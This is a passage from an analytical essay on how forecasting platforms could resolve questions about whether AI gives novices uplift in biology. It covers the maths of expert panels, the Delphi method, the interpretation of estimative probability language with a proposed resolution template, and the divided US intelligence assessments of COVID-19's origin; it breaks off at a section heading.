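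or about 84%. (The 10 and the 5 count the possible groups of three and four members.) For a forecaster who starts with a 60% belief in uplift, a YES from this panel should raise the belief to 89%, and a NO should lower it to 23%. A NO caused by the imaginary cautious institute's silence lowered it only to 52%.

Experts seldom err independently, because they read the same papers and learned from the same teachers. If half the time all five share one error or insight, they are right or wrong together in those cases, still with a 70% chance of being right. The panel's accuracy is then

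0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.837 = 0.77

Adding members doesn't help much. Nine independent members would reach a correct majority 90% of the time, but with the same amount of sharing that falls to 80%, and no panel of any size could exceed 85%. A majority vote can even be less accurate than a single member. If each member has a 40% chance of being right on a difficult question, five independent members reach a correct majority 32% of the time.

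The laboratory trial shows how experts could come to share an error. Its published data made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle, until Rodriguez and colleagues found how many participants had used the wrong DNA fragments. Even five excellent, careful panellists who relied on the published trial would all have blamed poor technique for failures that began with choosing the wrong fragments.

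### Choosing the members

Whoever picks the panel's members can strongly influence its answer. Suppose two of the five members will vote YES whatever the evidence, and the other three are each independently right 70% of the time. When there is no uplift, the panel votes NO only if all three are right. This happens 34% of the time, so the panel wrongly votes YES in about two cases out of three.

Organisers may still want well-known advocates on the panel, since each camp is more likely to accept a result if its own people took part. Pairing one committed YES voter with one committed NO voter removes the bias, but the other three members then decide the result alone, and they are right 78% of the time instead of 84%. It would be better to have the advocates submit evidence and leave the voting to others.

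But experts without public views are hard to find. A week after the Academies' study appeared, one member of its committee wrote on The Connected Ideas Project that the truth about AI and biology was "neither so dire nor so utopian" as people claimed. That position is moderate, but anyone considering the writer for a later panel would already know roughly what they think.

Conflicts of interest are just as common. The National Academies list the committee's members with their employers, who included Microsoft and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks as well as universities and government laboratories. The members served as individuals, and nine outside experts reviewed a draft, though they didn't see the final version. A forecasting platform that excluded everyone with ties to AI companies or biosecurity funders would lose many of the people who know the models best. It could accept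 past jobs and grants if members disclose them, but it should turn away anyone who:

- works for a developer whose model is at issue
- has money on the question
- has published a forecast that the vote could vindicate.

Developers, campaigners and traders may also lobby panel members. If one of five independent members agrees to vote NO regardless of the evidence, the panel's chance of resolving YES when uplift is real falls from 84% to 65%.

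One defence against lobbying is to name a pool of 15 experts when the question opens and pick five of them at random at the deadline. A lobbyist who has won over three of the 15 has only about a 2% chance of getting all three on the panel. If the five panelists were named at the start, winning over three would decide the vote. Random selection can't correct a pool that leans one way, though, and experts who agreed to serve in 2026 may refuse in 2029.

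### The evidence packet and secret material

Panel members need a common packet of evidence with a cut-off date, and whoever assembles it has nearly as much influence as whoever picks the panel. AISI's study of written protocols would point towards YES if it were the only evidence in the packet, while the laboratory trial alone would point towards NO. Letting outsiders submit documents, and publishing a list of the documents the organisers rejected, would make a slanted packet easier to spot. But busy people read long packets badly, and an error in a common packet can mislead every member. Members should be able to ask for the underlying data, such as the notebooks and chat transcripts from the laboratory trial.

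A panel with security clearances could consult intelligence or CAISI's unpublished results, but it couldn't fully publish its reasons, and the government that grants the clearances would gain some control over who serves. A developer that provides confidential data might also gain a right to review the panel's findings.

The best solution is often to ask the panel whether the evidence that is public by the deadline shows uplift. Members can answer that without a security clearance. However, the question will resolve NO when uplift exists but only governments or companies know about it.

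### Private votes and the Delphi method

Members should write down their votes and reasons before they discuss the question. If they all follow the first confident speaker, the panel is only as accurate as that person, which is 70% in the example above.

The Delphi method takes this precaution further. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* traces the method to the US military in the 1950s and says it was meant to stop strong personalities from dominating a group. A typical study has these steps.

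1. Each expert answers privately and may give reasons.
2. The organisers circulate the answers and reasons without names.
3. Each expert reconsiders and either revises the answer or keeps it.
4. The organisers repeat the process until the answers meet a stopping rule.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a variant called IDEA ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"), which adds a group discussion between two rounds of private estimates. Group discussion suits a resolving panel better than a purely written exchange because one member may know of a flaw in a study that the others have missed, and they can question that member immediately.

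The organisers must fix the stopping rule before the first round. Delphi researchers have no agreed definition of consensus, and a review of Delphi studies found that most had no formal criterion, but most of those still reported a consensus. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, set a rule for its five-point ratings of who is vulnerable to AI risks and who is responsible for them. At least 90% of the answers had to be within one point of the median, and more than 60% had to equal it. In a panel of five, ratings of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5 would pass, but 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5 would not.

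A yes-or-no vote needs only a threshold. The table shows how different thresholds affect the result for a panel of five independent members who are each right 70% of the time.

| Votes needed for YES | Chance of YES if uplift is real | Chance of YES if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 84% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 53% | 3% |
| 5 of 5 | 17% | 0.2% |

Requiring unanimity makes this panel miss real uplift five times out of six. If the rules instead require four votes for either answer and annul the question otherwise, the panel is right 53% of the time, wrong 3%, and reaches no answer 44%.

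The panel should publish its vote count and each member's reasons. The Academies' committee issued a single consensus text, so readers can't tell whether any of the 12 members had doubts. Written reasons would also show whether a member had answered a different question, for instance by counting biology graduates as novices. But signed reasons expose members to pressure, and specialists may recognise a colleague's argument even if it is unsigned.

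Opinions differ on how much a Delphi result shows. *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care* cites research that found Delphi more accurate than other ways of reaching group consensus. But the same paper recommends it for questions without clear right or wrong answers, where accuracy is hard to check. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) holds that the method supports a claim about "expert consensus" and nothing stronger. That view seems safer for a resolver, because circulating answers can spread mistakes as easily as it corrects them.

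### How far experts agree about AI and biological risk

Experts agree most readily on general statements. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) convened specialists from universities, industry and government, who broadly agreed that AI is reshaping biological risk. Some stressed chatbots, which may help a wider range of people, while others stressed specialised design tools, which may let skilled people do more damage. They could all endorse the general statement and still split on whether AI gives novices uplift.

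Numerical estimates show more disagreement. According to Williams in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, superforecasters in a 2022 forecasting tournament mostly gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than biorisk experts did. The exception was natural pathogens, for which the superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was 0.85%.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a smaller gap in its 2025 survey of experts and leading forecasters. It recruited the experts from top molecular biology laboratories, a consortium of engineering biologists, think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity. People who attend such workshops may be unusually worried about AI, but the generalist forecasters gave similar answers, so the recruitment probably didn't distort the results much.

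The respondents also thought safeguards could remove most of the added danger. If AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.25%. With protections against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%.

The two groups agreed with each other, but both were inaccurate. OpenAI's o3 soon matched the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test, years before most participants had expected any model to do so. A panel drawn from either group would probably have voted, wrongly, that this would not happen by 2026.

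On the laboratory trial, experts made the opposite error and overestimated how much AI would help. The median forecasts in the survey by Parry and colleagues were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the LLM group, but the trial found no such gain. The virologists' median forecast for the internet group was 30%, over four times the true rate, so they overestimated the novices themselves, not only the help AI would give them. The superforecasters came closest, with 8%. None of the differences between respondent groups was statistically significant, so the survey is weak evidence for preferring forecasters to virologists on a panel.

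### Whether convergence shows accuracy

Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again after learning the trial's results and seeing one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The middle half of the original answers had ranged from 0.005% to 1%, and this range became much narrower.

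The respondents may have converged because the trial taught them something or because they didn't want to be outliers. The survey can't separate the two, since everyone received both kinds of information together. What happens in 2028 also won't show whether 0.2% was a better estimate than 0.3%, because both imply that an outbreak that year is very unlikely.

Convergence alone doesn't reduce error. If five experts predict success rates of 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%, and the true rate is 5%, they are wrong by 25 percentage points on average. If they talk and all settle on 30%, they are still wrong by 25 points but look much more certain.

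The respondents made one prediction that a future trial could test. The median respondent expected 7% of the LLM group to succeed if researchers repeated the experiment with 2026 models, and half the answers lay between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, that range spans about one participant. Rodriguez and colleagues have since found that the 2025 models handled poorly written questions much worse than 2026 models do. A repeat could therefore produce a success rate well above the 6% to 7.5% range.

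### Scoring forecasts against later judges

A platform can also score forecasts directly against a panel's opinion, without resolving the question YES or NO. For example, it could score each forecast *p* as (*p* − *m*)², where *m* is the probability of uplift that a panel gives in 2030. This is the Brier formula with *m* in place of the outcome, and it gives forecasters credit for small differences in probability. The Forecasting Research Institute has worked on similar problems, and *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* lists incentives for truthful long-run forecasts among the institute's earlier projects.

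The drawback is that forecasters will predict the judges' answer. A forecaster who has good private reasons to put uplift at 80%, but is sure the panel will say 40%, gets the best score by reporting 40%. People who read the forecasts then never learn the private information. An honest forecast gets the best score only if the forecaster expects the judges to see the same evidence and weigh it in the same way. A panel that meets years later, after more trials, will come closer to meeting this condition than one that meets next month.

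Using other forecasters as the judges is cheaper but riskier. If everyone expects everyone else to say 40%, they can all report 40% and get perfect scores whatever the truth is. A platform can reduce this risk by hiding other people's forecasts and mixing in questions that resolve on measurements, such as the success rate in a planned trial. But forecasters can still tell the two kinds of question apart and give their honest opinions only on the measurable ones.

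### The cost of a panel

Expert panels are slow and expensive. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI changes the risk from cyber attacks. A single ransomware scenario had ten risk factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to supply 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds. A process like this takes weeks or months, and the experts expect payment.

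Resolving one yes-or-no question takes far less work, but panel members still have to read the evidence. Five experts working for three days at $1,000 a day would cost $15,000, which is hard to justify for a play-money market with six traders. A platform could pay for one panel instead of ten by opening ten questions, picking one at random at the deadline for a panel to resolve, and canceling the rest. Forecasters wouldn't know which question would count, so they would have reason to answer all ten honestly. However, forecasts on the nine canceled questions would never be scored.

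Language models are a cheaper substitute for human members, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* includes a simulated Delphi panel of "LLM experts". But *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with those of humans and had a positive bias. Five copies of one model would also tend to make the same mistakes, so if the model is right 70% of the time, a majority vote may be right only slightly more often. The model's developer would also have an interest in the verdict, because the panel would be judging the developer's products or those of its competitors.

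## Turning hedged official language into a resolution

A convened panel can vote YES or NO, but most authorities publish written statements, so a resolver has to decide whether a hedged sentence is strong enough to count as a YES. American intelligence analysts had the same problem in 1951, as the CIA's Sherman Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

### The "serious possibility" of an invasion

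In March 1951 Kent and his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates approved a report concluding that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds.

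Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20, although everyone had agreed to the same sentence. If a forecasting question had required the board to judge an attack more likely than not, its members would have disagreed about the resolution.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded with a table of five terms. "Probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" meant about 93%, give or take 6. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, treated "may", "might" and "could" as synonyms for it, and ruled out modifiers such as "serious". Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", resisted, and one accused him of trying to give language "a bogus precision". Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion survey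 by Wark, found general agreement on "probable" and much disagreement about other terms.

### Three official scales

Several institutions have since adopted estimative language, meaning words tied to stated ranges of probability. American intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued as *Analytic Standards* (2015). British agencies use the Probability Yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, which appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, has a third scale, set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

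| US intelligence (ICD 203) | UK intelligence (Yardstick) | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| **Likely: 55–80%** | **Likely: about 55–75%** | **Likely: 66–100%** |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
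| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |

"Likely" covers a different range on each scale. A 60% chance of uplift is "likely" on the American and British scales but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. An 85% chance is "very likely" on the American scale, "highly likely" on the British scale and only "likely" on the IPCC's. If a question requires an authority to call uplift "very likely", a body using the IPCC's scale must therefore put the chance higher than one using the American scale.

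The IPCC's ranges overlap on purpose, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". The British scale has gaps instead, so it has no term for a chance of 38% or exactly 50%.

### Probability and analytic confidence

Analytic confidence is an institution's rating of how good the basis for a judgment is. British analysts rate their confidence high, moderate or low based on their information, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. The IPCC has five levels, based on the evidence and how much experts agree. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors not to interpret these levels as probabilities.

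Suppose an American agency writes: "AI likely gives novices uplift in growing viruses. We have low confidence in this judgment." "Likely" means a probability of 55–80%. The low confidence doesn't reduce that probability, so the agency still considers uplift more likely than not. Some US agencies likewise considered one explanation of COVID-19's origin more likely than not, but with low confidence. Low confidence means the judgment could easily change. If the agency had relied on one trial of eight people, a second trial might move its estimate from 65% to 40%, whereas after ten large trials one more result would hardly change it.

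A resolver who treated "low confidence" as a 30% chance of being right and multiplied it by 65% would get about 20%, and wrongly conclude that the agency thought uplift unlikely. Kent warned against a similar mistake with "we believe it likely". In his system, "we believe" and "likely" each meant about 75%, and multiplying them gives 56%, which is not what an analyst using the phrase would have meant.

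To avoid confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability word in the same sentence. Earlier estimates had used confidence language without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University, including the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which turned out to be wrong. Congress addressed the problem in a 2004 law, and the first version of ICD 203 followed in 2007.

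### How readers understand the words

An official scale helps only if readers apply it, and experiments show that many don't. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, recruited 223 people around the University of Illinois and showed them 13 sentences from an IPCC report, some slightly altered. For each sentence, participants estimated the probability they thought the IPCC meant. A quarter put "very likely" below 70%, although the IPCC means at least 90%. When the sentences didn't include numbers, the median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Printing the official range beside each term cut the share of estimates outside that range from 53% to 41%.

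The pattern held internationally. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, reports a survey of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Budescu's *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016) puts the number of valid responses at almost 11,000. In every sample, readers took the IPCC's words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

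Readers understand the probability terms in intelligence reports no better. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people statements from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities each term conveyed. When readers had no guide to the terms, their ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average. Putting numbers in brackets beside the words raised this to 66%. A link to the full table, or a box that appeared when the reader hovered over the word, made little difference.

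*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) tested 1,202 people on NATO's probability scale, where "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" means 10–40%. Participants read a forecast about whether half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or die. Among those who had seen the full scale beforehand, 40% gave an estimate in the official range when the forecast used only a word, compared with 69% when it used numbers, with or without the word.

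The most worrying result for resolvers came from the group given only words, whose median readings of "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%. More than a third of that group answered between 49% and 51%, and some of them may have meant "I don't know". With those answers excluded, both medians fell within NATO's ranges.

Question writers should therefore print the range next to the word in the criteria, as in "likely (55–80%)", because readers may never open a linked table. They could also choose ranges closer to ordinary usage. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales from the meanings people already give to the words, and readers understood these better than the official climate and intelligence scales. Such scales are more useful for interpreting reports from bodies that have no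 scale of their own, because applying one to an ICD 203 report would replace the authority's meaning with the public's.

### Language models as readers

A platform that resolves questions with a language model faces the same problem. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign probabilities to 11 expressions of likelihood. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. If a question requires an official judgment that uplift is more than 50% likely, a model could therefore accept "uplift is possible" as a YES.

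Asking the models to explain their answers made each one more consistent but increased the differences between them, so the choice of model could decide a borderline case. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared models with a table of 115 expressions drawn from studies of human readers. They also found that models often treat "possible" as expressing less uncertainty than people do. A platform can avoid the problem by giving the model a list of acceptable words instead of asking it to estimate what they mean.

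### The phrases in AI findings

Many of the hedges in reports on AI don't express a probability. The table sorts the commonest by what they describe.

| Phrase | What it describes | What it implies about the probability of uplift |
|---|---|---|
| "likely", "probably" | Probability | Above 50% on the official scales |
| "may", "might", "could" | Possibility | Above zero |
| "could not rule out" | A failed attempt to exclude uplift | Above an unstated cut-off, which may be close to zero |
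| "meaningful", "materially" | The size of the effect | Nothing |
| "suggests", "indicates" | The direction of the evidence | No stated amount |
| "no evidence that" | The result of a search | Depends on how good the search was |

Kent noted that "could" can also describe a capability. "The model could write a working protocol" may mean that it did so in a test, or that nobody knows whether it would, so a resolver should look for such a test.

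"Meaningful" and "materially" describe the size of an effect and can be paired with any probability. An institute might be 99% sure that AI gives novices a tiny amount of help, or think there is a 5% chance that it helps them enormously. The best-known sentence on novices in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, for example, includes a word for size and two hedges but doesn't estimate a probability.

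"No evidence that" can come from a thorough search or from no search at all. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of novices' odds of success. Suppose a forecaster is 60% sure that AI doubles those odds and otherwise thinks it has no effect. If the trial has a 5% chance of a false positive, then

P(doubling, given no significant result) = (0.6 × 0.64) / (0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.50

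The forecaster's belief should fall only from 60% to about 50%. An institute could accurately summarise the trial's main result as "no evidence that AI helps novices", but a resolver shouldn't take that to mean uplift is unlikely.

### Why "could not rule out" cannot support a YES

Suppose an institute rules out uplift only when the probability of uplift falls below some small value ε. "We could not rule out uplift" then means

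P(uplift) ≥ ε

If ε is 1%, the institute would use the phrase whether the probability was 2% or 90%. Since readers don't know ε, the phrase gives them no usable lower bound, let alone the 50% that a finding of probable uplift requires. Kent's comparison was to a three-legged horse in a race, which could win but which nobody should bet on.

Treating "could not rule out" as a YES leads to contradictions. In the laboratory trial, the researchers could not rule out that AI more than doubled novices' success rate, and they also could not rule out that AI cut it by three quarters. At most one of these can be true, so they can't both be more likely than not. A resolver who counted the phrase as a YES would have to use the same trial to resolve one question YES for a large benefit and another YES for a large harm.

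If AI gave no uplift, accepting the phrase would also make the institutes with the weakest tests the most likely to trigger a false YES. A trial with ten participants can rule out very little, while one with 10,000 can rule out all but small effects.

Expert witnesses in court use similar wording. *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence* examined an Australian case in which a fingerprint expert used the phrase "cannot be excluded", while a biologist reported that the DNA evidence was about 760 million times more likely under one explanation than under the other. A jury can judge the strength of the DNA evidence from the biologist's number, but "cannot be excluded" could describe the only plausible suspect or one of thousands.

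It is also wrong to convert "could not rule out" into 50%, as some of Mandel and Irwin's participants may have done with words they found hard to quantify. The IPCC tells its authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. "Could not rule out" can still be a good reason for safeguards, and a forecaster may reasonably raise their estimate a little on hearing it. But an authority that uses the phrase isn't asserting that uplift exists, so a resolver needs another sentence in which the same authority does.

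### A template for the criteria

The following wording puts these distinctions into resolution criteria. The question writer fills in the brackets.

The question resolves YES if [authority] publishes a statement by [date] that AI increases [group]'s success at [task], and the statement meets all four conditions:

1. **Verb.** The authority asserts the finding outright or introduces it with "find", "conclude", "judge", "assess", "determine" or "believe". "Suggest", "indicate", "warn", "may", "might", "could" and "could not rule out" do not qualify.
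2. **Probability.** Any probability word attached to the finding is "likely" or stronger, and its whole range on the authority's published scale is above 50%. "Likely" means 55–80% under ICD 203, about 55–75% on the UK Yardstick and 66–100% for the IPCC.
3. **Confidence.** If the finding has a qualifying probability word, any confidence rating is acceptable. If it has a confidence rating but no probability word, the rating must be "high".
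4. **No scale.** If the authority has no published scale, "likely", "probably", "more likely than not" and stronger terms qualify. The resolver does not convert any other hedge into a number.

The 50% cut-off works because it doesn't split "likely" on any of the three scales. A 70% cut-off would split the American range, so the resolver couldn't tell whether an analyst who wrote "likely" had meant 60% or 75%.

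The third condition treats a lone confidence rating differently because "we have low confidence that AI helps novices" is ambiguous. An intelligence analyst might mean that AI probably helps but the evidence is thin, while most other people would mean that they doubt it.

An increase of any size satisfies the template. A question writer who wants to require a large increase should add a number, such as a doubling of the success rate, because "meaningful" would let the authority decide how large. British intelligence bodies may also use terms from outside the Yardstick, but under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* they should explain what such terms mean. A resolver can then apply the second condition to that explanation.

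### Three invented statements

Suppose a question uses the template to ask whether an institute will find that AI increases novices' success at growing a virus in a laboratory, and the institute has no published scale. The table shows how three possible statements would resolve the question.

| | Statement | Result | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | "We conclude that the models we tested increase novices' success at growing a virus." | YES | "conclude", with no hedge |
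| Hedged | "We could not rule out that these models may give novices meaningful help in growing a virus." | NO | "could not rule out" and "may" |
| Mixed | "These models could help novices plan an attack. We judge it likely that they increase novices' success at growing a virus. Our confidence is low, because we have run only one small trial." | YES | "judge it likely" |

A resolver who searched for key words might wrongly answer YES on the hedged statement, since it contains "meaningful", "novices" and "virus". The mixed statement does resolve the question YES, although a resolver might refuse because it starts with "could" and ends with low confidence. Its first sentence is about planning an attack, which the question doesn't ask about, and its last leaves the probability unchanged. The question would resolve NO if its writer had required at least moderate confidence, or if the institute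 had written "there is a realistic possibility" instead of "we judge it likely". Even a British agency using the Yardstick would mean less than 50% by "realistic possibility".

The template's main drawback is that the question will more often resolve NO when uplift is real. Suppose that, when uplift is real, an institute writes "likely" or something stronger 10% of the time and only "could not rule out" 50% of the time. When there is no uplift, the figures are 1% and 40%. The template would then miss 90% of real uplift. If "could not rule out" also counted, the question would miss only 40%, but a YES would be much weaker evidence. A forecaster who starts with a 60% belief in uplift would rise to 94% after a YES under the template, but only to 69% after a YES under the looser rule.

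### Whether the template invents precision

AISI and CAISI are technical institutes, not intelligence agencies, so neither ICD 203 nor the Yardstick governs how they write. Critics could therefore object that a resolver who reads AISI's "likely" as 55–80% is imposing a range that nobody at AISI chose. Kent's "poets" made much the same complaint. The UK government explains that intelligence analysts use words because numbers could make their judgments seem overly precise.

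Publishing a scale doesn't guarantee that people will use it. A practitioner wrote in The Cipher Brief that American analysts are "quite unlikely" to apply ICD 203, defining that as less than 30% of the time. On ICD 203's own scale, "unlikely" means 20–45%. Experts may also choose words stronger than their evidence. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* compared the phrases face examiners chose with the calculated strength of the evidence. For the median comparison, 75% of the examiners chose a phrase that was too strong.

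The objection is a good one against assigning 70% to "likely" or 30% to "may", but it is weaker against the fourth condition, which requires only that the institute consider uplift more likely than not. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* notes that people usually take "likely" to mean more than 50%, typically 60–80%. Mandel and Irwin's results suggest that some readers don't, but with a list of accepted words, the decision doesn't depend on the resolver's own interpretation.

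If the criteria leave out the mapping, the resolver still has to decide whether "likely" is enough, and forecasters have to guess what the resolver will decide. The members of Kent's board used no numbers, which let them overlook a disagreement that ran from 20% to 80%.

A question writer can also ask the institute what its wording means, preferably before the question opens, and print the reply in the criteria. The reply should come from the institute as a whole. When the State Department asked Kent, he said 65%, but at least one colleague who had approved the same sentence would have said 20%.

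## Divided authorities: US intelligence agencies on the origin of COVID-19

American intelligence agencies have disagreed since 2021 about whether COVID-19 began with an infected animal or a laboratory research accident. Question writers can learn from the dispute because it resembles the one over AI uplift. In both, several official bodies share much of the same evidence, most have low confidence in their answers, and politicians care a great deal about the result. A forecasting question on what "US intelligence" had concluded could have resolved either way, depending on which agency's view counted and on what date.

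### The agencies' positions since 2021

In 2021 President Biden ordered a 90-day review of COVID-19's origin. ODNI, which oversees the intelligence agencies, released the main findings on 27 August and a fuller version on 29 October (ODNI, 2021). Every agency considered two explanations plausible: natural exposure to an infected animal and a "laboratory-associated incident". According to ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council (NIC), a group of senior analysts within ODNI, thought natural exposure most likely, with low confidence. One agency thought a laboratory incident most likely, with moderate confidence. Analysts at three others couldn't agree. ODNI didn't name any of the eight agencies.

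In 2023 Congress unanimously passed a law requiring ODNI to declassify information about possible links between the pandemic and the Wuhan Institute of Virology (WIV), a Chinese laboratory that studies coronaviruses. That June, ODNI (2023) identified the Department of Energy and the FBI as the two agencies that favoured a laboratory incident. The CIA and one unnamed agency were undecided, while the NIC and four others still favoured a natural origin. U.S. Right to Know's *Report shows U.S. intelligence on the Wuhan Institute of Virology is thin* criticised ODNI for giving no confidence levels this time.

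The totals imply that one undecided agency had moved to the laboratory side since 2021. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported in February 2023 that the Energy Department had made this change, but with low confidence.

The CIA publicly changed its position on 25 January 2025. CBS News reported that the agency now assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one, but still considered both plausible.

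| Body | August 2021 | June 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | Natural, low confidence | Natural | No change announced |
| Four unnamed agencies | Natural, low confidence | Natural | No change announced |
| FBI | Laboratory, moderate confidence | Laboratory | No change announced |
| Energy Department | Undecided | Laboratory | No change announced |
| CIA | Undecided | Undecided | Laboratory, low confidence |
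| One unnamed agency | Undecided | Undecided | No change announced |

The 2021 column assumes that no two agencies swapped sides before ODNI began naming them.

Later official statements were much more definite. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) is subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19". In June 2026, ODNI's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID* treated the virus's "lab-leak origins" as fact, without listing any agency's position or confidence. Another announcement, in ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026), said the Wuhan research was "now widely viewed" as the source of an accidental leak.

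### Why agencies with similar intelligence disagreed

According to ODNI's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, analysts from across the agencies spent two days in June 2021 comparing each intelligence report with both explanations. They found most reports fitted both, and they judged the rest not credible.

Evidence that fits two explanations equally well can't bring people who disagree closer together. If one analyst starts out thinking there is a 30% chance of a laboratory incident and another thinks there is a 70% chance, neither estimate will change however many reports the analysts read that are equally likely under both explanations. The agencies' starting assumptions therefore probably mattered a great deal.

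Analysts who favoured a natural origin pointed out that earlier coronavirus outbreaks, including SARS and MERS, had come from animals, and that far more hunters, farmers and traders than scientists handle wild animals in China. These analysts also thought WIV's behaviour in early 2020 showed that its staff hadn't known about the virus beforehand.

Analysts who favoured a laboratory incident began with where the outbreak started. The first known clusters were all in Wuhan, where the Wuhan Institute of Virology worked with related viruses under safety conditions they considered inadequate. The virus's closest known relatives in bats came from distant Yunnan Province, and researchers carrying samples could have brought the virus to the city.

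Each side could also explain the biggest gap in its case. Nobody had found an infected source animal, but in earlier outbreaks the search had taken years, and sometimes the animal was never found. ODNI had no sign that WIV had held the virus before the pandemic, but researchers might have caught it without identifying it. Reports that several WIV researchers fell ill in autumn 2019 didn't support either side, because their symptoms could have had many causes.

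ODNI attributed most of the disagreement to how agencies weighed intelligence reports, scientific papers and the gaps in both. Differences in expertise may also have contributed, since the FBI investigates crimes and the Energy Department runs national laboratories that employ biologists. Both favoured a laboratory incident "for different reasons", but ODNI didn't publish either agency's reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether their agreement counts as independent evidence. If the reasons were incompatible, at least one agency's reasoning was wrong.

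How analysts divide up the possibilities can matter as much as the evidence. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* reports that in May 2020 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an Energy Department laboratory, gave "equal weight" to three explanations: natural emergence, a laboratory leak of a natural virus and a laboratory leak of a modified one. If equal weight means one-third each, the probability of a leak of either kind is 67%, which American intelligence agencies would call "likely". An analyst who gave equal weight to just two explanations, natural origin and laboratory leak, would have put the probability of a leak at 50%.

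ODNI's definition of a laboratory-associated incident is also broader than most people would expect, because it includes infections that researchers catch while collecting samples from animals. If a scientist caught a natural virus while sampling bats in a cave, the infection would count even though nothing had leaked from a laboratory. A forecasting question about a "lab leak" could resolve NO in that case even if every agency had correctly found a laboratory-associated incident.

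### What prompted each change

The *Journal* attributed the Energy Department's change to new intelligence, but the government hasn't published it, so outsiders can't judge how strong it was.

The CIA said for years that it couldn't decide how COVID-19 originated. In the last weeks of the Biden administration, the agency's director, William Burns, asked his analysts and scientists to make a clear determination, a senior official said in KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab*. The agency's shift to calling a lab origin more likely didn't come from new intelligence.

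An instruction like that can change an official position without changing anyone's beliefs. If the CIA's analysts had thought all along that a laboratory incident was 55% likely, they could reasonably have said they were undecided in 2023 and that it was "more likely than not" in 2025. Similarly, if a minister told an AI institute to stop hedging, the institute could change "we cannot determine whether novices benefit" to "novices probably benefit" without running a new test, and a forecasting question would resolve YES.

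A *Daily Mail* headline claimed that the CIA now said COVID "DID" come from a Chinese laboratory. The fact-checking organisation Science Feedback concluded that the headline misrepresented the CIA's assessment. The agency had only said which explanation it leaned towards, so a resolver who relied on headlines could have wrongly answered YES to a question on whether the CIA had established the origin.

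### Allegations of political influence

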